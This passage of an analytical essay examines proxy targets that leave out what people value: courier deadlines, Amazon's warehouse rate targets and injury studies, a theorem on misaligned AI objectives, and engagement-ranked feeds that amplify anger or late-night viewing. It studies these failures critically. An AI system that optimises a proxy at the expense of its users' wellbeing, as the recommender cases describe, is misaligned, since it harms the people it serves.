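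The extra time is also small. Beijing Daily's *“红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏”* (2026), a report on the first month of the Beijing trial, follows a Meituan team leader who had gained seven or eight minutes by the end of the lunchtime rush. He usually takes eight to ten orders in that time, so he gained about a minute per order at most. He said it was enough for him to walk up the stairs instead of running. Riders get the extra time only if they have the app's navigation open, and many experienced riders leave it off because they know their routes.

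Meituan told Sixth Tone that it had already estimated red-light time when it set deadlines, though less precisely. The pause will give riders more time only if Meituan doesn't shorten the deadlines to offset it. Suppose a 30-minute deadline had included two minutes for lights. If Meituan cut it to 28 minutes and then added the actual wait, riders would gain no time on average, although those who met unusually long lights would still benefit.

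In the August plan, the platforms also agreed to calculate delivery times with an average speed of no more than 15 km/h, which could do more to stop a feedback loop. A 3 km ride would then count as at least 12 minutes, even if riders averaged 20 km/h and did it in nine, so fast riding could no longer shorten that part of the estimate. However, Sixth Tone describes the limit as applying to the arrival time that customers see, and it protects riders only if their own deadlines follow the same rule.

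### Claims about accidents

Li reports that riders' traffic violations and accidents in Shanghai declined after the 2025 changes there, but gives no figures or comparison with other cities. A Meituan representative made a more modest claim, telling City News Service that rider protections had stayed "broadly stable" during the company's trials. Neither provides independent accident data.

Ji and Beijing Daily quote the same Meituan team leader on the benefits for safety, so their accounts are not independent evidence. He told Beijing Daily that far fewer of his riders now run red lights. But Meituan also monitors red-light running, riding against traffic and speeding, and riders with too many violations have to attend training in person or lose the next week's orders. Even if his impression is correct, it does not show which measure reduced red-light running.

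Suzhou's pilot began on 31 July, some Beijing districts followed in August, and other cities had to wait. Because of this staggered introduction, hospital or police records of injured riders could show whether injuries fell first in the places that changed first. Those records would also be less influenced by the platforms' interests than figures from their apps.

### Counting items in Amazon's warehouses

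In December 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”*, a report on Amazon's warehouses. It draws on 135 interviews with workers and a small number of internal Amazon studies. Amazon supplied only eight internal documents about those studies and no emails, so the committee had to piece together much of their history.

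In jobs such as picking, which means taking items out of storage, Amazon counts the items a worker handles per hour and calls this the rate. The committee describes automatic disciplinary write-ups for the slowest 5 per cent of workers. In October 2020, only people working at less than half the expected rate received them, and the committee could not establish whether that restriction still applies.

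Amazon replied that it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving, adjusted for the season, so it asks only for what most workers have shown they can do. This method is unlikely to set an impossible target, but it could create the same feedback loop as the couriers' deadlines. If worried workers speed up, the site's average rises, and the next week's expectation may rise with it. Neither Amazon nor the committee gives figures that would show whether this happens.

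Amazon says it doesn't use fixed quotas. Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that New York's labour department has opened an investigation into whether a Staten Island warehouse broke state rules on disclosing quotas and on ergonomics.

### Project Soteria

Injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell in the spring of 2020 to 40 per cent below their 2019 level. The company set up Project Soteria to find out why. Its analysts studied about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks and tested 42 possible causes, including the weight each person lifted and the number of items they handled.

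Demand at the site, work rate and total weight lifted correlated most strongly with injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for slow work. Amazon had paused those write-ups at the start of the pandemic, and Soteria concluded that the pause had helped reduce injuries. It also estimated that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15 per cent.

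Soteria's August 2020 report states that Amazon's leaders had turned down its first two proposals, listed at the top of the table. They asked instead for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". The last row comes from a later study, Project Elderwand.

| Proposal | Reason for it | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause on discipline for slow work | Injuries fell during the pause | Declined |
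| Test more flexible time off | Workers with more of it reported fewer injuries | Declined |
| Write up the slowest 3 per cent instead of 5 | Write-ups went with higher risk | Adopted in October 2020, later reversed |
| Move pickers to another job for a quarter of the shift | Strain injuries halved in a trial at one site | Ran the trial; the committee found no sign that it became permanent |
| Wait 10 to 15 seconds before a robot brings the next shelf | Faster work went with more injuries at robotic sites | Declined after a second team's review |
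| Limit pickers to 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift | More repetitions strain the lower back | Tried some software, set no limit |

The results of the job-rotation trial don't fit a simple trade-off between speed and safety. Pickers' average rate first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was above 300.

In 2022 Amazon had a second team of economists and engineers, Core AI, review Soteria's work. Core AI found no statistically significant causal effect of speed on injuries. In its data, workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty".

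Core AI acknowledged a serious weakness in this finding. It could compare a worker's speed and injuries only on the same day. People who are already in pain tend to slow down, so an injured worker would appear in the data as a slow worker who got injured. Core AI also had no data on the rates managers expected, so it could not test whether high targets cause injuries by making people rush.

The same problem affects Soteria's result on write-ups. If a picker with a sore shoulder slows down, gets a write-up and reports the injury a week later, the write-up appears to have raised the risk of injury. The pandemic also changed many things at once, and workers with unlimited time off may have rested at home without reporting an injury. An Amazon economist testified that Soteria had not properly accounted for other causes. That criticism seems fair, but it does not explain the decisions Amazon's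 leaders made in 2020, two years before the review.

### Project Elderwand

Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, studied pickers in robotic warehouses. It set an upper limit of 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 per hour after breaks, to protect the lower back. The average picker made 2,398, and some sites exceeded 3,000. Four pickers told the committee that Amazon expected at least 350 an hour.

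Elderwand estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (damage to muscles, tendons, nerves or joints) by 19.1 per cent. The number of movements would also fall by 19.1 per cent, from 2,398 to 1,940, so Elderwand appears to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of movements. But Elderwand also found that injury risk rose by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent with each additional 100 items. If those are relative increases, handling 458 fewer items would reduce the risk by only 3 or 4 per cent.

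The project proposed software that would make pickers take a break if they were on course to exceed the limit. Amazon approved a small trial to look for disruption to its operations. According to Elderwand's own document, the trial would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. But an Amazon witness in a Washington state case explained that the software could not enforce the limit, so the trial did not establish whether fewer repetitions would prevent injuries. Amazon could have limited repetitions in other ways, such as by lowering expected rates.

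### Amazon's reply and the injury figures

Amazon argues that speed does not cause injuries, because injuries fell as deliveries got faster. Between 2019 and 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries, which need more than first aid, fell by 28 per cent, and injuries that kept people off work fell by 75 per cent. The company attributes faster delivery to storing products closer to customers and removing steps along the way. Its listed safety measures include adjustable workstations and software that directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height.

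A court has also ruled in Amazon's favor. Washington state had cited the company for endangering workers, and a judge threw out the citations after six weeks of testimony, which included criticism of Soteria. Amazon says the decision survived an appeal. The ruling deserves weight because the judge heard witnesses from both sides. However, the judge ruled only that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, which is different from finding that the pace was safe.

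The committee calculated Amazon's recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers from the company's official filings. The second column gives the US average for warehouses with at least 1,000 workers, the comparison Amazon prefers.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All large US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

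The committee objects that 2019 was an unusually bad year. Amazon's injury rate in 2017 was about 7.3, so by 2023 it had improved by only about 10 per cent. But Amazon reports that its US warehouse injury rate in 2025 was 39 per cent below 2019 and 16 per cent below 2024. Applying the 39 per cent fall to the committee's 2019 figure gives a rate of about 5.5, which is also clearly below the 2017 rate. Injuries that kept warehouse workers off work were 79 per cent below 2019 in 2025, but no lower than in 2024.

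Comparisons with other companies support the committee's position. Amazon employs nearly 80 per cent of workers in large US warehouses, so the average in the table mostly reflects Amazon. The committee found that Amazon's injury rate was nearly double that of all other US warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) reports that a union coalition found a similar gap in serious injuries for 2024. In courier and delivery operations, however, Amazon's 2023 rate was 6.3, below the industry average of 9.7.

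These totals don't show whether work pace causes injuries. A parcel can arrive a day sooner because it shipped from a nearer warehouse, even if the person who picked it worked no faster. Amazon explains its faster deliveries this way, which weakens its argument, because the same trend could occur even if faster picking did injure people. Injuries rose in 2021 after speed-related discipline returned, as Soteria's findings would suggest, but the pandemic was also receding and demand was changing.

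The injury rate is itself a proxy, and it depends on which treatments count as more than first aid. The committee alleges that on-site clinics delay referrals to doctors, which would keep some injuries out of the figures. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation found only minor clerical errors in its records.

Better evidence comes from an independent study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, summarised by IBTimes UK. The study compared robotic and conventional Amazon warehouses, using records from more than 150 sites between 2016 and 2019. The robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. An internal Amazon analysis from 2022 also found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at robotic sites, but a weak one or none at several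 other kinds of site. Both studies are observational, and the independent one uses old data. Together they make it likely that pace contributed to injuries at robotic sites, at least in those years, but they give little support for the same claim about all Amazon sites.

### When an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that omit something people value. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. A machine maximises a proxy that includes only J of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and once these resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.

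Suppose a warehouse has only two attributes, speed (a) and safety (b), and its value to the designer is a + b. Limited resources require that a² + b² ≤ 100, the form of constraint that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in an example with four attributes. Safety cannot fall below zero. A machine maximises speed alone.

| Speed | Safety | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
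| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the proxy works, because a little more speed lowers safety by less than one point. Each further point of speed lowers safety by more than the one before, and the final point removes all the safety that is left. By the first theorem, if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If any safety were left, the machine could give up a little of it for speed and raise its score, so the process would not yet have settled.

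That alone does not make the outcome bad, since the gain in speed might be worth it. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it must be bad. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to something impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimizing the proxy can then reduce the total value below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

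The result also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the machine optimises it all the way. Amazon's warehouses meet these assumptions only in part:

- Pace and recovery do compete for the same hours and the same muscles. But better shelves and nearer stock increase what is possible, while the theorem keeps the limits fixed. The job-rotation trial suggests that Amazon had not yet reached those limits, because injuries fell and speed eventually rose.
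- Amazon does measure injuries, and they cost it money. In August 2020 Soteria looked for the highest work rate that would keep injuries below a set level, so its objective included them. Lasting pain that never becomes a recordable injury fits the idea of an omitted attribute better.
- Managers change their targets, workers quit and regulators intervene, so nobody pursues a single fixed measure without limit.

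The theorem therefore explains why pressure to work faster can erode whatever nobody measures, but it cannot show that Amazon's injuries had to rise. The couriers' old deadlines fit the theorem more closely, because riders had limited time, the platform penalised lateness, and obeying traffic lights earned them nothing. Truck drivers who speed to deliver within their legal hours face much the same choice.

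Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how changing the proxy can help. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

U is the total value, C is the use of resources and sᵢ is the level of the attribute. In the example, the sensitivities start at 1/12 for speed and 1/16 for safety, so speed is the better target. Once speed reaches 8 and safety has dropped to 6, the sensitivities have swapped, and the designer should already have switched to safety. If the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between corrections, a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is guaranteed to increase U.

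The Chinese platforms made this kind of correction when they began monitoring traffic violations and pausing the delivery countdown at red lights. But the guarantee holds only if corrections keep pace with the optimisation, and these came about six years after Renwu described riders racing the countdown.

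## Engagement as the target in recommendation systems

The goal of a recommendation system is to show people posts, videos or articles that they are glad to have seen. The usual proxy is engagement, measured by signals such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies. Engagement can mislead because people often do things on impulse that they would not choose on reflection. Unlike warehouse workers or couriers, users have no target to meet and rarely try to manipulate the figures.

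A learned model does most of the optimising for engagement, and engineers add to it by keeping the new versions that raise engagement further. People who write posts and make videos also adapt to what the system ranks highly.

### How a feed is ranked

About 42 million people a day use X, formerly Twitter, and write some 400 million posts, but each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025). The platform removes illegal material and picks a set of candidate posts for each user. A model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of action, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification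 of divisive content on social media*. The program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The table applies this to two invented posts, with a weight of 1 for a like.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 27 |
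|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of her new garden | 10% | 0.5% | 0.105 | 0.235 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 4% | 2% | 0.060 | 0.580 |

The garden post ranks above the insult if a reply counts as much as a like, but the order reverses when a reply counts four times as much. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which would put the insult first.

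The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both columns. More accurate predictions would not help, because the program would only become better at finding posts that provoke replies. A sensible reason for giving replies a high weight is that they are rare and would otherwise hardly affect the order. But the formula counts a reply the same whether it thanks the author or insults her.

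### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people watched for longer over videos that got more clicks. A click shows only that the title and picture attracted someone, so ranking by clicks rewards misleading titles. Suppose 10 per cent of people click on a misleading video and leave after 20 seconds, while 4 per cent click on an honest one and stay for five minutes. The misleading video gets more clicks, but it averages 2 seconds of watch time each time YouTube shows it, compared with 12 for the honest one.

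*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes Google's explanation at the time, which was that more viewing signals that people are "happier with the content they've found". This is a reasonable inference when the alternative is a viewer who leaves after 20 seconds, but much less obvious when the viewer is still watching at 2 am.

Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, argued that the new measure rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that the rest of the media is lying watch more YouTube. Thomas and Uminsky repeat his argument but don't measure the effect. Later studies, summarised by Milli and colleagues, found that people often reached extreme political channels through links on other sites or their own subscriptions, although many had believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such videos step by step. Recommendations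 may still contribute, but the popularity of these videos is poor evidence that they do.

Chaslot also collected about 85,000 videos in one week of April 2019 and found that YouTube recommended the Russian state broadcaster RT alongside videos from an unusually wide range of channels. He took this as a sign that RT had learned to manipulate the system, which would be an adversarial failure. But the RT video in question had only about 55,000 views, and a count of recommendations does not show how a video got them.

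YouTube kept watch time but added other signals, such as surveys of viewers' satisfaction. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules.

### Facebook's points for conversation

Facebook changed its feed in January 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that passively reading articles or watching videos might be less good for people than talking with friends. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook after the change. Facebook was trying to fix its proxy by choosing actions that seemed more closely tied to people's well-being.

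The Wall Street Journal described the scoring in 2021, using leaked internal documents. A like earned one point, a reaction such as an angry or laughing face earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. According to the newspaper, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well under the new system. Some European parties had told the company that they now posted more attacks on their opponents.

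Facebook later reduced some of these rewards. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that an angry reaction was originally worth five likes, but that Facebook cut its weight several times and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the newspaper, the company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and were just as active. If that is right, rewarding angry reactions had done harm without raising engagement. Both newspapers relied on documents that staff wrote for internal debates, and these documents are better evidence of what employees believed than of how large the effects were.

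### Why clicks cannot reveal regret

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do. The paper introduces the problem with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping that someone will take it away.

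Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. The other is thoughtful, looks ahead, and decides whether to visit the platform at all. After each item, the thoughtful side remains interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, the user wants to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive side. Each item tempts the impulsive side with probability p, which the researchers call moreishness.

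While interest lasts, each item is worth v on average. The time it takes could have been worth W elsewhere. The averages for one visit are then

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra items, which take time and provide no value. Both formulas assume the visit is worth making. If the net value would be negative, the thoughtful side stays away. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

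| Feed | q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More temptation | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Long interest, some temptation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Short interest, strong temptation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

From the same starting point, longer interest and more temptation both double the length of a visit, but longer interest doubles the value to the user while more temptation halves it. An experiment that recorded only engagement would show the same result for both changes.

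More data on visits would not help the platform tell the last two feeds apart, because swapping p and q changes neither the average visit length nor the share of visits of any given length. With unlimited records, the platform could work out that one of p and q is 0.9 and the other 0.8, but not which is p.

If the platform keeps raising p from the starting point, visits get longer until p reaches 10/11, where they average 15 items and the user gains nothing from them. If p goes any higher, the user stops coming and engagement falls to zero. This matches the case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes an account.

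Temptation isn't always bad in the model, because more tempting items may also be better. If v rises from 3 towards 3.8 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user does best at p = 0.5, with a net value of 11. Engagement can also be a poor proxy without temptation, for instance when people spend longer on a series of instructional videos than on the one short video that would have answered their question. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

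A platform can't determine which kind of feed it has from the number of items viewed alone. It could ask people how many items they had wanted to view. In the table's last two rows, the answers would average 10 and 5, although people viewed 14 items in both. The platform could also track how many people choose to visit at all, since the thoughtful side makes that decision.

The model treats the preferences of the user's thoughtful side as the real ones, which not everyone will accept. Someone who complains about an evening lost to videos may still have enjoyed it. The model also assumes that users can foresee the average value of a visit. Because it is theoretical, it can show that long visits are compatible with regret, but not how often people regret them.

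### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Several studies have found that hostile political posts get more engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found this on Facebook and Twitter, but its results were correlational and could not show what the platforms' ranking contributed. People may see hostile posts simply because they follow hostile accounts.

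Milli and colleagues dealt with this by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, which were not ranked by predicted engagement. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions, reporting their own, and saying whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets.

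The table shows the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological feed, in standard deviations of the chronological feed. "Other side" means the political group the participant opposes.

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| The same, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
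| Authors' hostility to their political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results were similar when the language model GPT-4 rated the tweets' content.

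The last two rows are the most important for judging engagement as a proxy. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. Yet participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. For political content, optimising for engagement clearly moved the feed away from what participants wanted. For the feed as a whole, it brought a small improvement, which is disappointing given the amount of optimisation but is not the same kind of failure.

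The audit captured a few moments in 2023, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. It also measured how people felt immediately after reading a tweet. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, changed the ranking and found no significant effect on users' hostility to the other political side over periods of up to three months. That experiment could not detect slower effects, such as users writing angrier posts because the ranking rewards them.

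### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

However, nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed. People who choose on reflection may therefore choose a more comfortable feed that does not improve their opinion of their opponents.

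Milli and colleagues had very few tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked about half of them. A platform with millions of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The researchers also tried a variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more posts from their own side.

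Survey answers also contain errors. People may give the answer that sounds respectable, get tired after rating 20 tweets, or say they want long investigative articles that they never open. Most users don't answer surveys, so a platform has to train a model to predict what they would have said. If the platform ranks posts by those predictions, it is optimising another proxy, and posts that only resemble the ones people approve of will rank higher.

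Platforms already use users' stated preferences to some extent in ranking. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. If so, a company could rely somewhat more on stated preferences without losing money. But engagement still dominates ranking, partly because surveys produce far less data.

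### Replies on X

Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in autumn 2024. They asked 715 US users about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and independence, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then checked which posts X chose for its main feed from the accounts these users followed.

People tended to follow accounts that expressed values they shared (average rank correlation 0.30). X's selection from those accounts' posts correlated slightly negatively with the users' values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat study found a slight match for Republicans.

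Replies may explain part of this. Participants mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, the ranking counts the reply as interest, and X shows them more of the same. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but a weight of 27 would offset their small share.

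This fits the garden example well, but Epstein and colleagues did not test the loop directly. Their evidence on individual engagement comes from 961 actions by 149 people. The weight comes from code published in 2023, and X may have changed it by the time of the study.

### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

A recommender learns from whatever users do, including how they respond to attempts to help them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

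The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 am, it added a fixed bonus to the reminder videos' ranking scores for these users until one of the videos appeared in their feed. It left the rest of the ranking formula unchanged. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group.

About 18 per cent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. During the campaign week, the whole campaign group used the app 14.75 per cent more late at night than the control group and 2.18 per cent more overall. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

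Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, which gave them little chance to reveal an interest. The reminders gave them that chance, and the system learned from their response. Its later recommendations suited them better, so they stayed longer.

The random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign raised late-night use. The evidence for the explanation is weaker but still considerable:

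- The effect outlasted the bonus, which a passing curiosity about the reminders would not explain.
- Topics popular with fans of celebrity videos generally gained a larger share of recommendations, and other topics lost share.
- Live-stream viewing, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change.

Some results fit less well. Celebrity entertainment, the interest the system had supposedly discovered, gained less than games did. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos on nearly every topic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices within each topic, but acknowledge they cannot rule out a general increase in attachment to the platform. They also estimate that seeing a reminder because of the campaign raised a user's late-night viewing by 93 per cent, a surprisingly large effect that needs replication on another platform.

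The campaign did not change the system's target. The ranking formula had no penalty for late-night viewing, so the system used the new information only to raise engagement. A penalty on scores after 1 am would have been a more direct way to get people to bed, though it would have reduced the platform's viewing time. Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or satisfaction. Some users may have been happier with the new feed, but the campaign failed at its own goal of reducing viewing at night.

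### Stated interests and clicks in a news app

If clicks are a poor guide to what people want, a platform could ask them to list their interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared such lists with clicks in a mobile news app from January to June 2026.

For 77 per cent of 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. When Park matched each user's clicks with another user's list of interests, the figure was still 62 per cent, because many people share the same popular interests. Agreement was much lower between a user's full stated list and their three most-clicked categories. The number of categories in both sets, divided by the number in either, averaged 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled lists.

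The second measure is somewhat harsh, because someone who lists eight interests and clicks most on three of them scores only 0.375. Still, the lists clearly leave out much of what people open. A person who chose "science" and "sport" may open election stories because it is election week.

Clicks depend on what the app displays as well as on what people want. About 65 per cent of clicks came through headline sections. Of the clicks that Park could check, only 11 per cent were on articles in that day's personalised list, compared with about 9 per cent expected by chance. An engineer who judged the recommender by all clicks would mostly be measuring the headlines. The logs also don't record whether users read the articles they opened.

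Neither record can be treated as the true preference and used to judge the other. Users could also edit their lists, and the app kept only the latest version, so some of the agreement may come from people updating their listed interests to match what they had been reading.

### When more engagement means better matches

Engagement can also rise because a system gets better at finding things people like. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, a study of 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommendation system from the start of the period, while the other received every improvement Netflix made.

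| Measure per subscriber | Change with the improved system |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Titles given a thumbs up | +0.57% |

The improved system recommended the most popular titles less and moderately popular ones more. Aridor and colleagues argue that the older system recommended hits when it had too little information about a subscriber's taste. With better predictions, some subscribers who would have ignored a hit found something they wanted to watch.

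The number of well-liked titles rose, but the share of played titles that received a thumbs up fell slightly, as did the share watched for at least 30 minutes. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles, which tend to suit them less well than their first choices. A subscriber who used to watch four good films and now watches five good ones and a dull one sees a smaller share of good films but is probably better off. The researchers tried to separate the extra titles from the rest, but could not establish whether the match between subscribers and titles had improved or worsened.

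This is fairly good evidence that engagement and satisfaction can improve together, and Netflix's business model makes that more likely. Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so an extra hour of viewing benefits the company mainly if it makes them stay. Netflix uses plays and thumbs ratings as short-term proxies for retention. A service funded by advertising earns money from the extra hour even if the viewer regrets it.

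Netflix employees wrote the study. The thumbs up is not an independent check, because Netflix trains its recommender partly on thumbs, and one of the changes in the experiment adjusted how much weight thumbs and other actions receive. The rise in thumbs therefore has the same weakness as a self-driving planner's high score on the formula it trained on. Viewing time is not conclusive either, since someone who stays up too late watching a series also passes the 30-minute mark. Netflix could get better evidence by asking random samples of both groups a few days later whether they were glad they had watched what they did, as long as it didn't train on the answers.

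## Testing a proxy against past experiments

A platform can test a short-term engagement measure against its past randomised experiments, which usually number in the thousands. Each experiment shows how a change affected that measure. The longer ones also show how the change affected the company's north star metric, a long-term outcome the company cares about more, such as whether people still use the service six months later. A surrogate is a short-term measure that predicts a change's effect on the north star metric.

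Companies rely on proxies because the outcome itself is slow to appear and noisy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Running experiments for longer would not always help, because most changes barely affect whether people stay. Reliably detecting a rise in retention from 90.0 to 90.1 per cent would take about 1.4 million people in each group.

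### Why a correlation between users is not enough

People who watch more films on a streaming service are more likely to keep their subscription. Getting them to watch more would not necessarily keep them subscribed, because people with a lot of free time may be more likely both to watch films and to stay subscribed. For a proxy to work, the effect of a change on the proxy has to match its effect on the outcome.

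Suppose a service starts playing the next episode automatically. The invented figures below cover three groups of equal size.

| Free time | Weekly hours, old version | Subscribed a year later, old | Weekly hours, new version | Subscribed a year later, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 2 | 60% | 6 | 55% |
| Some | 6 | 75% | 10 | 70% |
| A lot | 10 | 90% | 14 | 85% |
| Average | 6 | 75% | 10 | 70% |

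Under either version, people who watch four more hours are 15 percentage points more likely to stay. An analyst who relied on that pattern would expect the new version to raise retention from 75 to 90 per cent, but retention falls to 70. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a change raises a proxy that is positively correlated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that rules this out. He was writing about clinical trials, where doctors may use a white-blood-cell count as a surrogate for deaths from AIDS. Once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment a person received must give no further information about the outcome. The streaming example violates this condition because, among people who watch six hours a week, 75 per cent of those on the old version stay, compared with 55 per cent of those on the new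 one.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits the condition into two requirements. Nothing unmeasured may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, and the whole effect of the change must pass through the surrogate. The first requirement fails here because free time is unmeasured and affects both viewing hours and cancellations. The second holds if automatic play makes people cancel only because they regret the long evenings of viewing, but it fails if automatic play also annoys people who switch it off at once, since that effect does not pass through viewing hours.

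Statistical adjustment may not solve the problem. The music service Pandora varied its number of adverts in a 21-month experiment, so researchers could compare the true effects with estimates from ordinary user data. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls for differences between users.

### The surrogate index

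A single short-term measure rarely captures everything a change does. Susan Athey and colleagues therefore proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index, in three steps:

1. In historical data, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from short-term measures and users' earlier characteristics.
2. Apply the model to everyone in a new short experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the old version's group from the average in the new version's group.

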